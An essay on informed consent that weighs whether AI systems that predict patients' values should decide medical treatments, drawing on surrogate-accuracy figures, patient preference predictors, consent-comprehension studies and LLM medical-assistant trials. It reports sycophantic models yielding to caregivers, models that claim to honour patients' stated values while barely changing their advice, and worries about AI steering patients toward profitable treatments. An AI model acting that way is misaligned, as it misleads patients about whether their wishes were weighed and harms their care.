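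Better medical knowledge alone improves the machine's overall score only slightly. Raising its score on the facts from the doctor's 0.95 to 0.99 adds less than three points, and even a machine that never made a medical mistake would reach only 0.68 if it judged values as accurately as relatives do. To overtake the patient's 0.76, a machine that scores 0.99 on the facts has to get her values right about 77% of the time (0.76 / 0.99 ≈ 0.77). A larger gap in medical knowledge therefore barely threatens the argument from knowledge, but a machine that is good at judging what patients value does threaten it.

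The multiplication assumes that the two kinds of error are independent. They may not be, because a frightened patient could misjudge both the danger of an operation and how much she would mind the alternative. But this matters little, because the patient always scores higher than the guessing doctor. Whatever the correlation, her score stays between 0.75 and 0.80 and the doctor's between 0.63 and 0.68. The machine's break-even point lies between 75% and 81%, depending on the correlation.

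The model also assumes that either error spoils the choice, which is too strict for many treatments. Nearly everyone wants a broken arm set, so a doctor who knows nothing about the patient will still choose correctly. If there are only two options, two mistakes can also cancel out. Allowing for that gives the doctor a 0.66 chance of choosing correctly, the patient a 0.77 chance, and the machine a break-even point of 78%. The model fits best where reasonable people with the same facts would choose differently, as with Susan's mastectomy.

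The 0.68 may also understate how well surrogates judge a patient's values. Shalowitz and colleagues measured whether surrogates predicted her choice, which partly reflects what she believes about the facts. Some of the surrogates' errors may therefore be disagreements about medicine, in which case the model underrates doctors.

The figure of 0.68 for accuracy on values is unfair to doctors whose patients are awake, because those doctors can ask. If asking raised a doctor's accuracy to 0.85, he would choose correctly 81% of the time, more often than a patient who decides after ordinary advice. This is a problem for anyone who justifies informed consent by knowledge alone, since that argument supports having the patient describe her priorities and the doctor then pick the treatment. It is an excellent reason to ask patients what they want but a weaker reason to let them decide, which is why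 other defences of consent do not depend on who knows best.

Better advice also strengthens the case for letting the patient decide. If a good explanation raised her chance of having the facts right from 0.80 to 0.90, her score would rise to 0.86, and the machine would need to identify her values correctly 86% of the time to match it. If she could absorb all of the machine's medical knowledge, that figure would rise to 95%, which is as accurate as she is about her own values. A more capable machine therefore strengthens both the case for letting it decide and the case for letting her decide, and the balance depends on how much of its knowledge she can absorb and use.

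Mulley and colleagues report several cases in which advice changed patients' choices. After men with an enlarged prostate learned about the sexual side effects of surgery, 40% fewer preferred it. In a Toronto trial, a decision aid cut the share of patients with stable angina who wanted heart surgery from 75% to 58%. In a British trial, the share of women who had surgery for abnormal menstrual bleeding fell from 48% to 38%, but these women had received an interview about their preferences as well as a decision aid. Some of them may have needed help working out their values as well as learning the facts, and if so, 0.95 is too high.

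### Predicting a silent patient

Researchers have been trying to build an algorithm that estimates which treatment a patient who cannot speak for herself would choose. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed one called a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and look for correlations between their answers and features such as age or sex. For an unconscious patient who had left no instructions, the algorithm would then predict her choice from what similar people tend to want.

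Critics objected that even if this were accurate, it would not respect the patient's autonomy, because her treatment would depend on what other people of her age and sex had said. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposed taking a large language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots, and training it further on material from the individual patient, such as her earlier treatment decisions. Doctors and relatives could then consult something like a simulation of her.

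Nobody had finished and formally tested that design by early 2026, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics. The closest prototype used somewhat different methods and reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. That was about as good as human surrogates, or slightly better, but below the 77% in the toy model. The prototype's developers included Starke and Jox, who had earlier said it was overly optimistic to expect such a system to work in the near future.

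GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave similar results. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested it with discrete choice experiments, in which people pick between hypothetical treatments that differ in features such as benefit and side effects. The model saw some of the choices and predicted others, and in the first experiment it was right 70.5% of the time. In another, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten and then levelled off. Much stronger models are now available and may do better, but the plateau may also reflect how much ten or twenty answers can reveal about anybody.

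A predictor can reach 70% accuracy with little information about the individual patient. If 70% of patients prefer the safer of two drugs, an algorithm that always predicts the safer drug will be right 70% of the time. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the earlier results as predictions of average choices from patients with similar preferences, and leaves open whether models can predict the choices of people who differ. Unusual patients, like the man in Singapore's parliamentary example who dreaded dry skin, most need a good predictor.

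Earp and colleagues cite a higher figure, "about 85%", from a study outside medicine in which a language model read transcripts of long interviews and predicted what the interviewees would say about their attitudes and preferences. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024), the original study, reports that number as a ratio. The model matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as often as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. They repeated about 81% of their answers, so the model's plain accuracy was about 69%. That is almost the same as the surrogates' accuracy, whereas a plain accuracy of 85% would be well above the break-even point.

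The 81% suggests that people do not report their own opinions with perfect reliability. If patients were that unreliable about treatment, the toy patient's score would fall to 0.65, the same as the guessing doctor's, and the machine would need only about 66%. That comparison is probably too harsh on patients, because people give offhand answers to survey questions they hardly care about and are likely to think longer about losing a breast.

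Earp and colleagues explain why it is even harder to test a predictor on the patients it is meant for. There may be no record of what an incapacitated patient wanted, and nobody can ask her. If she dies, she can't say afterwards whether the decision was right. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her answer. Researchers therefore test predictors on healthy or competent people facing imagined illnesses, or on patients close to losing capacity. Earp and colleagues rightly point out that human surrogates face the same problem, and they argue that the sensible course is to compare the methods with each other.

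### Evidence or imitation

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that personalized patient preference predictors (P4s) fail whether or not the patient left good evidence of her wishes. Suppose a woman once wrote to her sister that she would never want to live on a ventilator. Her family would do better to read the message than to consult a model trained on it, because training strips out whom she was writing to, when, and whether she was joking. Now suppose she never wrote anything relevant. The model will still produce an answer, perhaps in her writing style, but it will be based on patterns from the general population. The family may then mistake this statistical guess for her own wishes.

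Marchegiani proposes a patient preference retriever instead. It would search the patient's messages and records for relevant statements, show them word for word with their date and context, and sort them into those for and against the treatment. The patient's relatives and doctors would then decide.

The warning about false voices is convincing, because people could mistake a personalized predictor's output for the patient's own voice more easily than they could a demographic predictor's. Marchegiani is also right that the interview study only weakly supports personalized predictors, because the researchers put each transcript into the model's prompt rather than retraining the model on a lifetime of emails.

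But patients often leave some evidence of their wishes without stating them clearly. A man may never have mentioned ventilators, yet have turned down two operations, nursed his father through a long decline and complained for years about hospitals. A retriever could find all of this, but somebody would still have to work out whether he would want a ventilator. Marchegiani gives that job to the relatives, who got about a third of such predictions wrong in the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed. Relatives might do better with the evidence in front of them, but prior discussion with the patient had not made their predictions more accurate. It would therefore be worth testing a retriever against a predictor before assuming that relatives will interpret the evidence better.

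The dispute is also partly about how a model reaches its prediction, as well as whether the prediction is accurate. Marchegiani would object to a model that correctly predicted a patient's choice from a correlation between watching horror films and refusing life support, because the prediction would not be based on the patient's own values. Someone who cares only about giving patients what they would have chosen would have no reason to object.

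### When the patient can speak

All of these predictors are for patients who can't decide. Their designers don't propose using them for patients who can, and predicting unconscious patients' choices well would not by itself be a reason to do so. But the toy machine is compared with a patient who can speak. It has an advantage the predictors lack, because she can tell it what she cares about, and it then has to use what she says.

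Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether a patient's stated values change the treatment a language model recommends. The study used GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Each model read two cases, one about a patient on chemotherapy and one about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added one of twelve statements in the patient's voice, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The statements covered both sides of six issues, and a control version stated no preference. The model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

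The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations changed much less. On average, the aggressiveness rating shifted by only 0.13 to 0.27 of the possible range, or roughly half a point to one point on the five-point scale. When a statement clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1 always moved in the expected direction, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only five times in eight.

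The models also had different defaults. When given no patient preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 3.5 for aggressiveness on average, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2.0. A patient who didn't say what she wanted would therefore get some of the developer's defaults without knowing it, much as Susan got her surgeon's.

A small shift is not always a mistake. If one treatment is clearly better, a patient's mild dislike of side effects shouldn't change the advice much, and Basu had no panel of doctors to judge how far each recommendation should have moved. The experiment was a pilot study that used only two cases, ran each combination once and relied on the models' ratings of their own advice. Its most useful finding is probably the gap between how the models acknowledged a patient's values and how much their advice changed. A patient who reads "since quality of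 life matters most to you" will assume that the recommendation took her wishes into account.

Prompts meant to make the models more sensitive to patients' values had mixed effects. When Basu told GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning, its recommendations became slightly less sensitive to them. Telling it to score each treatment against several criteria helped a little, as did telling it to disclose its own leanings, but neither gain was statistically significant.

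These results are compatible with those of Mishra and colleagues, whose models gave way far too easily when a caregiver pressed for a worse treatment, though the two sets of results look odd side by side and the studies differ in many ways. A model can satisfy a demand for a particular treatment without considering the patient, but to act on the patient's values it has to work out which treatment serves them. A merely agreeable model will appear to be doing this until someone checks its recommendations.

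On this evidence, machines have not reached the toy model's break-even point, though none of the studies measured exactly what the model needs. Machines are close enough to that point, and improving fast enough, that it would be unwise to base a permanent right on their falling short of it.

### If the machine knows better

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and co-author of *Nudge*, wrote in a book review excerpted by Hot Air (2013) that whether Mill was right is "largely an empirical question", and that research on human error was already weakening the foundations of Mill's argument. His more cautious *Back to Mill?* (2020) argues that the law should presume in favour of people's choices when they are adequately informed and reasonably free from bias, but that people can choose the wrong means to their own ends. A patient who wants above all to see her grandchildren grow up but keeps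 skipping her blood pressure tablets may be making that kind of mistake, and someone could correct it without questioning what she wants.

AI could correct such mistakes one person at a time. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, describes "Choice Engines", systems that learn about a person and recommend what to choose. His main examples are cars and pensions. Many car buyers seem to give too little weight to future fuel costs, and one study he cites found that they treat a dollar of those costs like 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. A label aimed at everybody may miss the people who need it. Calorie labels, for example, seem to have more effect on people who already have good self-control. A Choice Engine could direct its advice only to people with less self-control.

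In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein returns to Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who both defended free choice largely by appeal to what the chooser knows. McCord points out that if people should decide because they know best, that reason weakens when a machine comes to know better. The same is true in the toy model, where nothing favours the patient once the machine passes 77%.

Sunstein wants Choice Engines to leave people free to reject their recommendations, because people care about different things. He also calls for legal safeguards against systems that manipulate their users or serve someone else's interests. The concern about serving someone else's interests is Mill's point about motive. A hospital's AI could model a patient's values more accurately than she can state them, and the hospital could use that information to sell her the more profitable operation. Still, Sunstein calls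 the presumption in favour of free choice "only a presumption", which evidence about welfare could in principle defeat.

His examples also favour the machine. Anyone can add up fuel costs and see that a buyer has lost money by her own standards, but medical choices often can't be checked this way. C, who refused dialysis despite a good chance of recovery, gave her future very little weight. A Choice Engine might classify this as present bias, the tendency to neglect one's later self, and steer her towards dialysis, or it might classify it as a value and leave her alone. More data about C would not obviously have settled whether it was a bias or a value.

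McCord presses this point against Sunstein. The Choice Engine is meant to identify what a person would choose if she were informed and free from bias, but whoever builds the engine decides what counts as bias. The same problem affects the 77% figure. If "getting her values right" means predicting what she will say, a patient who can speak is right by definition, and no machine can be more accurate. If it means predicting what an idealized version of her would say, a machine might be more accurate than she is, but nobody could check, because the idealized version can't be asked. The difficulty that Earp and colleagues describe for unconscious patients would then apply to everyone.

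### Choosing as practice

In his main reply to Sunstein, McCord accepts that the machine may be right about each decision, but he thinks Sunstein overlooks part of Mill's argument. Mill also writes in *On Liberty* that people's mental and moral powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". Somebody who lets a machine weigh her options for ten years may end up with better cars, investments and treatments than she would have chosen, but no practice in working out what she wants. She could always overrule the machine, but she would be less and less able to judge when she should. A better machine would make this problem worse, because she would have more reason to defer to it.

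This is a serious objection to handing over a lifetime of choices, but the evidence for it is weaker than the argument. McCord cites a study in which school students with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower in later exams without it. Those students lost practice at solving problems that had right answers. It's plausible that people lose the ability to judge what matters to them in the same way, but the study didn't test that.

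The objection is also weaker in medicine than McCord's general version suggests, because few patients choose between a mastectomy and hormone therapy often enough to get better at it. If the only reason for a patient to decide were what she learns by deciding, she could reasonably let the machine decide about her cancer and practise on smaller matters. The objection is stronger for long illnesses such as diabetes, where the patient makes decisions nearly every day and has to rely on her own judgement between appointments.

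Choosing might also form the chooser even when she decides only once, because many patients have no settled view about a treatment until they have to choose. Susan dreaded surgery but accepted it, and she found out what she wanted only when she heard what her friend had done. Before that conversation, she may have had no definite preference for a surgeon or a machine to discover. A machine could perhaps have predicted what she would choose. But if her view depended partly on whom she talked to and which questions they asked, she could have reached several different answers, and a machine that picked one would have been making up her mind for her.

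## How much a patient has to understand

A patient who makes her own decision can use only the part of her adviser's knowledge that she takes in. In the toy model, how much she took in largely determined whether she or the machine would choose better. How much she needs to take in depends on what she is supposed to understand.

A patient offered a new tablet to prevent strokes could understand three things about her decision. The first is that she can choose between this tablet, another treatment and no treatment. The second is what each option could do to her life, including how much the tablet lowers her chance of a stroke and how often it damages the liver. The third is how the tablet works inside her body. She can understand some of these without the others. Most people who take aspirin for a headache know they don't have to take it and expect the headache to go, but couldn't explain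 what aspirin does to an enzyme.

English law is concerned with whether patients understand their options and the effects of each. In paragraph 90 of *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court said the doctor's conversation with the patient should aim to ensure that she understands how serious her condition is, and the expected benefits and risks of the treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. The justices did not mention how the treatment works. They also quoted General Medical Council guidance that doctors should explain the options, "including the option to have no treatment", and mention any serious harm, however unlikely, and less serious harms that happen often.

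The conversation is meant to help the patient understand, but the doctor's duty is only to take reasonable care, and the patient may decline to hear about the risks. So a patient can give legally valid consent while understanding very little about what might go wrong.

Gutmann Koch (2024) wants American law to put less weight on technical disclosure and to make doctors responsible for making sure patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. Hospitals could then no longer treat a signature as proof that a patient understood. But the law would need a rule for patients who are still confused after several explanations, and there would be many of them.

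### What people grasp when they agree

Most research on understanding concerns clinical trials, where participants have to agree to an experiment as well as a treatment. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants, some of them parents answering for their children.

| Kind of understanding | Subject | Share who understood |
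|---|---|---|
| That there is a choice | Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| That there is a choice | Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% |
| That there is a choice | Other treatment available after withdrawing | 64.1% |
| What may happen | Potential benefits | 74.0% |
| What may happen | Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| What may happen | Could name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| How the study works | Its purpose | 69.6% |
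| How the study works | It compares treatments | 62.9% |
| How the study works | Placebo | 53.3% |
| How the study works | Chance decides who gets which treatment | 52.1% |

Participants did worst on how their study worked, which is probably the least harmful gap. But about a quarter did not know they could leave, and 45% could not name a single risk. Understanding did not improve over the thirty years the studies covered.

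The figures partly measure memory. Some researchers questioned people within an hour of the consent conversation, while one team questioned nearly 1,800 people roughly five years after a cholesterol trial. Someone who weighed the risks carefully before agreeing gave informed consent, even if they forgot those risks months later.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed the 14 studies they found that had published a questionnaire testing what participants knew. Between 10% and 96% of participants understood randomization, depending on the study. In Mali, 85% of urban participants in a malaria vaccine trial knew that taking part was voluntary, but only 21% of rural participants did. An Italian team let people consult the consent form while answering, and everyone in one group got the question about risks right. This suggests that some people who fail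 these tests could find the answer if they needed it.

The finding that worries me least at first sight may be the most serious: people misjudge how much they have understood.

In an Argentine study of 105 people in rheumatology trials, 51.4% rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested. A patient who doesn't realize she has misunderstood probably won't ask another question.

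Pietrzykowski and Smilowska argue that ordinary patients are unlikely to understand more than trial participants, because researchers probably explain things more thoroughly than busy doctors do. That is plausible for risks. But ordinary consent may be easier to understand, because the hardest items in the table, placebo and randomization, don't arise when someone agrees to a hip replacement.

Evidence from routine care is mixed. In *Any progress in informed consenting for cancer treatment*, a survey at a cancer centre, 75% of patients said their doctor had explained the goal of treatment very well or mostly well. Another 18% found the goal partly unclear, and 7%, most of them receiving palliative care, did not know it. A patient who doesn't know that her chemotherapy is meant to ease symptoms, not cure her, can hardly judge whether the nausea is worth it. Some 43% said that nobody had discussed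 alternatives, though some of them may have had no reasonable alternative. These are patients' own reports, and the Argentine result gives reason to expect that they make the doctors look better than they were.

### What better explanations achieve

Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 randomized trials of decision aids, which covered 71 decisions and included 107,698 participants, in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024).

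Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. People who used them were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and 0.72 times as likely to leave the decision to the clinician. They were also probably 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values, though the evidence for this was weaker. Using an aid during the consultation added a minute and a half. That figure could have supported the justices in *Montgomery*, who told doctors to have the conversation even when short of time.

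So patients' poor understanding is partly a result of how doctors explain things, and cheap tools improve it. But a gain of twelve points is modest for a patient who started out knowing very little, and she still knows far less than her doctor.

The trials provide less evidence on whether patients ended up better off. People who used decision aids regretted their choices about as much as people who didn't. Jordan (2024) notes in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* that no trial measured whether patients got the health outcomes they had said they preferred. Susan, who wished she had chosen hormone therapy, might have chosen it with an aid, but nobody has followed enough women like her to know whether they were later glad of their choice.

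### When the patient is a doctor

Doctors who fall ill already know far more than a decision aid is meant to teach. If ignorance keeps patients from choosing well, these doctors should choose noticeably better than other patients.

Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021), in *Is Great Information Good Enough*, compared doctors in the US military, as patients, with other military personnel. The doctors were only slightly more likely to get several kinds of care that health policy experts consider valuable and to avoid several that experts consider wasteful. Since few patients will ever know as much as a doctor, this small difference is roughly the most that patient education could achieve for these kinds of care.

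Research from Sweden produced a more surprising result. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used records for the whole population from 2005 to 2016 to see who followed 63 official guidelines on prescription drugs. One recommends statins after a heart attack, and others advise against certain antidepressants in pregnancy. The researchers counted a patient as having access to expertise if the patient, a partner, a parent or a child was a doctor.

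Patients without a doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for similar patients with one. The gap was 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 4.1) after adjusting for demographics, income and education. Having a doctor in the family was associated with lower adherence for 41 of the 63 guidelines, and the association was stronger when the researchers counted only patients who were doctors themselves.

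Doctors' families take more prescription drugs, but that can't fully explain the gap, because it was similar for guidelines to take a drug and guidelines to avoid one. Finkelstein and colleagues found better support for the idea that expertise makes people more willing to ignore advice that doesn't seem to serve them. The gap was widest for antibiotics, where the guidelines protect the public from resistant bacteria more than they help the person with the infection. It was also wider for some guidelines with weaker evidence, but it persisted for well-supported ones.

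These figures don't suggest that patients will follow a doctor's recommendation more often if she explains more. But following a guideline is not the same as choosing well, and the figures count a patient who skips a drug for a good reason that the guideline didn't anticipate as a failure. Finkelstein and colleagues don't settle whether the doctors' families knew something useful or were overconfident, and they cite other studies in which practitioners who departed from prescribing guidelines got worse results.

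The Swedish findings are also compatible with the Toronto trial, in which a decision aid made angina patients less likely to want surgery. Sensible patients disagree about surgery for stable angina, so learning the facts can easily change a patient's choice. Most guidelines cover cases where experts think one option is right for nearly everybody, and an uninformed patient can choose that option by following her doctor's advice.

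### The right answer on the screen

An AI system could give every patient something like a doctor in the family. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could use such a system. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on what the patient should do in each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 British adults what they would do and which conditions they suspected.

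Three groups of participants each had help from a different language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

Working alone from the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the model users, which still implies a success rate below half. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

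The transcripts show where the information went missing:

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 90.8–99.2%, depending on the model |
| Model mentions it while talking to a participant | 65.7–73.2% |
| Participant names it in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred largely because people gave the model incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the opening message left out necessary information in 16. Participants added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

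The larger loss came after the right condition had appeared on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly higher than the rate among the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

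The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested. Newer models may ask better questions and suggest fewer wrong conditions, but the researchers were unsure whether such gains would help real users. More medical knowledge alone could do little to reduce the second loss, because the models had often already given the right answer.

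People with some medical training seem to get much more from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those who used a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The trials differ in too many ways to compare directly, but medical students know which details to pass on and can tell when a suggestion doesn't fit.

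Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with an AI model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Mishra and colleagues also used simulated caregivers, which is another reason for caution about their results on sycophancy.

### A machine that helps with consent

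Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) point out in *Empowering Patient Autonomy* that patients often agree to surgery after one short talk with the surgeon, though nobody buys a house after so little discussion with the estate agent. They argue that big decisions normally come with a lot of support, which they call scaffolding, and that a language model could provide some of it.

Under one proposal, the doctor first talks to the patient about her condition and goals. The patient then goes home and questions a clinically validated AI system for as long as she likes, in her own language, including questions she thinks are too trivial for a doctor. The system sends the doctor a report on what the patient asked and where she still seems confused. The doctor goes over those points with her before asking for her consent.

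This arrangement avoids much of what went wrong for Bean and colleagues' participants. A doctor has already made the diagnosis, so the patient doesn't have to know which symptoms to mention, and a human checks what she understood from the conversation. The early evidence is modest but encouraging. *Consent-GPT*, an article on delegating consent to AI, cites research in which patients spent longer in consent conversations with AI systems, and their satisfaction and knowledge of the procedure stayed high.

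Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the system might steer patients by the order in which it presents the options, or because a company that profits from one treatment built it, and that patients may trust a computer's suggestions too readily. *Accountability for large language models in health care* argues that a confident tone and an appearance of completeness make such framing more powerful. Human doctors frame information too, and Allen and colleagues reply that auditors can at least check systematically how a model tends to frame it.

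If patients who used the system chose differently from patients who didn't, it would be difficult to tell whether it had pushed them or they had finally understood. Allen and colleagues expect well-supported patients to question recommendations more often, as the Swedish doctors' families did, for better or worse. They suggest checking whether patients' choices match their stated values, stay stable over time, and come with reasons the patients can explain. Those checks are sensible, but a skilful manipulator could pass them by first changing the patients' values.

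### Whether it is still consent

If valid consent requires a patient to understand everything the doctor has to tell her, many of the people in these studies did not validly consent. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, point out that hardly anyone acts as if this were true. Researchers did not halt their trials after seeing the survey results. In one project, an expert panel agreed on which facts people must understand before giving samples to a biobank, then learned that a third of potential donors did not understand them all, even after a second attempt. For several of those facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to turn away donors who failed to understand them.

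The demanding view comes chiefly from Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They treat real consent as an autonomous authorization, which requires substantial understanding. Without that understanding, a woman may think her doctor chose a drug because it suits her when a computer assigned it at random. She has then authorized treatment but is getting an experiment. Ethicists call this mistake the therapeutic misconception. *Informed consent, fair transaction and fond remembrance*, an essay from the American research ethics organization PRIMR, describes it as a real problem for Faden and Beauchamp's model because so many participants make it.

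Gopal Sreenivasan argued in 2003 that what a researcher must disclose and what a participant must understand are separate questions. On this kind of view, a fair opportunity to understand can be enough for valid consent, even if the participant doesn't take it.

Millum and Bromwich defend the separation with two cases. A drug has risks A, B, C and D. In the first case, the researcher knows only about A and B, tells the participant about both, and adds that there may be unknown risks. In the second, she also knows about C but keeps quiet about it. The participant understands the same things in both cases, yet his consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second, so the difference must lie in what the researcher did.

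They conclude that disclosure exists mainly to stop one person from illegitimately controlling another's decision by withholding what she would reasonably expect to hear. Dina McLellan's silence about shoulder dystocia fits that description very well. The participant needs to understand much less than she must be told. She has to know that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to.

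A defender of the demanding view could answer that a participant must understand every relevant fact the researcher knows. Millum and Bromwich ask why the researcher's knowledge should matter. If understanding is there to protect the participant's interests, a risk threatens those interests equally whether or not the researcher knows about it.

In *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance*, Keren and Lev accept that disclosure is meant to prevent ignorance that undermines autonomy, but they distinguish between error, which is believing something false, and suspending ignorance, which is having no belief either way. They argue that error often undermines consent, while suspending ignorance does not. This distinction can also explain Millum and Bromwich's cases, because the participant in the second case probably believes, falsely, that he has heard every risk the researcher knows about.

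A survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, which Millum and Bromwich cite, shows how much the choice of theory matters. The treatments in these trials had not been proven to be the best for the patients' type of cancer, but 29% of the patients said theirs had been, and another 40% were unsure. The table assumes that the researchers had explained this honestly and clearly.

| What consent requires | The 29% who were wrong | The 40% who were unsure |
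|---|---|---|
| Substantial understanding | Not valid | Probably not valid |
| A fair opportunity to understand | Valid | Valid |
| Nothing relevant withheld, and a basic grasp of what she is agreeing to | Usually valid | Valid |
| No error that undermines the decision | Often not valid | Valid |

Keren and Lev's distinction seems the most useful in practice, because it identifies the patients who most need another conversation. It also fits how the law treats a patient who declines to hear the risks, since she is ignorant but not mistaken. Its weakness is that a doctor can't easily tell which kind of ignorance a patient has, since patients like the Argentine participants who overrated their knowledge would have told him they understood enough.

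Millum and Bromwich's account has a different weakness. A doctor who quickly lists every risk in technical language has withheld nothing, but his patient may learn no more than if he had said nothing. In *Montgomery*, the justices dealt with this problem by requiring doctors to give information that the patient can comprehend. Millum and Bromwich do accept that the consent process has purposes besides making consent valid.

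### A tablet nobody can explain

Now suppose that large trials show that the stroke tablet works and how often it harms the liver, but nobody knows why it works. Doctors were in a similar position with general anaesthetics, which they gave for well over a century without a full explanation of how the drugs make people unconscious.

Faden and Beauchamp's view has some trouble here if read strictly. Millum and Bromwich classify it as requiring the patient to understand every true fact she would consider relevant. A patient might consider the mechanism relevant, and if nobody knows it, she could never validly consent, however good the trials were, which can't be right. A more generous reading requires substantial understanding of what anyone can tell her, including the fact that the mechanism is unknown.

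The other views more easily allow the patient to consent to taking the tablet. She has had as fair an opportunity to understand it as anyone could give her, and the doctor is not controlling her by withholding an explanation. On Keren and Lev's account, she can consent if she knows that the mechanism is a mystery, but her consent may not be valid if she has invented one. For example, if she decides that the tablet must thin the blood and stops taking her anticoagulant, her mistake about how it works has also misled her about what will happen to her.

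Patients therefore don't need to understand how a treatment works to consent to it, but it still matters to their decision if nobody knows how it works. Doctors use mechanisms to predict what trials haven't measured, such as harm after twenty years or a reaction with an unusual drug. If the mechanism is unknown, the patient has only the trial results, which are a weaker guide if she is older or sicker than the people in the trials. A doctor should tell her that the mechanism is unknown, since a reasonable patient might well prefer an older tablet whose long-term effects are known. The case would be harder if an adviser understood the mechanism but no human could follow it.

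### Outcomes that a patient can't imagine

The patient doesn't understand how the tablet works but knows what it is for, because they have a good idea of what life without a stroke is like. With an amputation, the patient can follow every word of a surgeon's five-minute explanation and still not know what it will be like to live without the leg.

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices of this sort in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, she argues, teach a person something she could not have learned any other way, and some also change what she cares about. Having a first child may do both, and so may gaining hearing after a lifetime of deafness. A person facing such a choice can't follow the usual advice to imagine each outcome and ask how much she would value it, because she can't imagine what the experience would be like. If the experience will also change her preferences,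 it isn't obvious whether her present or future preferences should count. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like and who she would become.

Ms B had been paralysed for about a year, so she knew a good deal about paralysis, but she had not lived at home after rehabilitation. The spinal surgeon who gave evidence in her case could tell her that most patients come to value that life. Such statistics are useful, and Paul may underrate how far they can replace imagination, since a person can sensibly choose a holiday based on other people's reviews. But they measure how patients feel after the experience has changed them, so Ms B could accept every figure and still not want to become one of those patients.

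A patient can still consent without knowing what an outcome will feel like. If she had to know, nobody could consent to a first amputation, and surgeons would have to either leave gangrene untreated or operate without permission. She can recognize that she doesn't know what the outcome will feel like, which Keren and Lev consider enough for valid consent, and her doctor can introduce her to people who have lived with the result.

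An AI system that helps patients clarify their values would need to question them with particular care. Allen and colleagues worry that its questions could suggest a trade-off between long life and quality of life before the patient has settled on one herself. They use the term "formative autonomy" for the way people sometimes form their preferences while choosing. If a patient facing an amputation is asked what she values, "I don't know yet" may be the accurate answer, and a system that keeps asking until it gets a number would record a preference she hasn't formed.

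## Why knowing more does not by itself give a right to decide

A patient who doesn't yet know what she wants might be glad to let her adviser choose, but some patients do know. Naomi, a 35-year-old Jehovah's Witness, is bleeding heavily from a spleen she ruptured in a cycling accident. Her surgeon tells her that she will almost certainly recover with a blood transfusion and will probably die tonight without one. She understands him, nobody is pressing her either way, and she refuses the transfusion.

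Suppose Naomi, a Jehovah's Witness, refuses a blood transfusion, and her surgeon is right about everything. He is right about the bleeding, and also right that God does not forbid transfusions, that she would go on to have a good life, and that she would one day be glad he had ignored her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some Witnesses believe that they must refuse blood, but not that a forced transfusion would send them to hell. Naomi shares this view. A forced transfusion wouldn't ruin her life even by her own standards, so the argument that patients know best what they value can't support her right to refuse.

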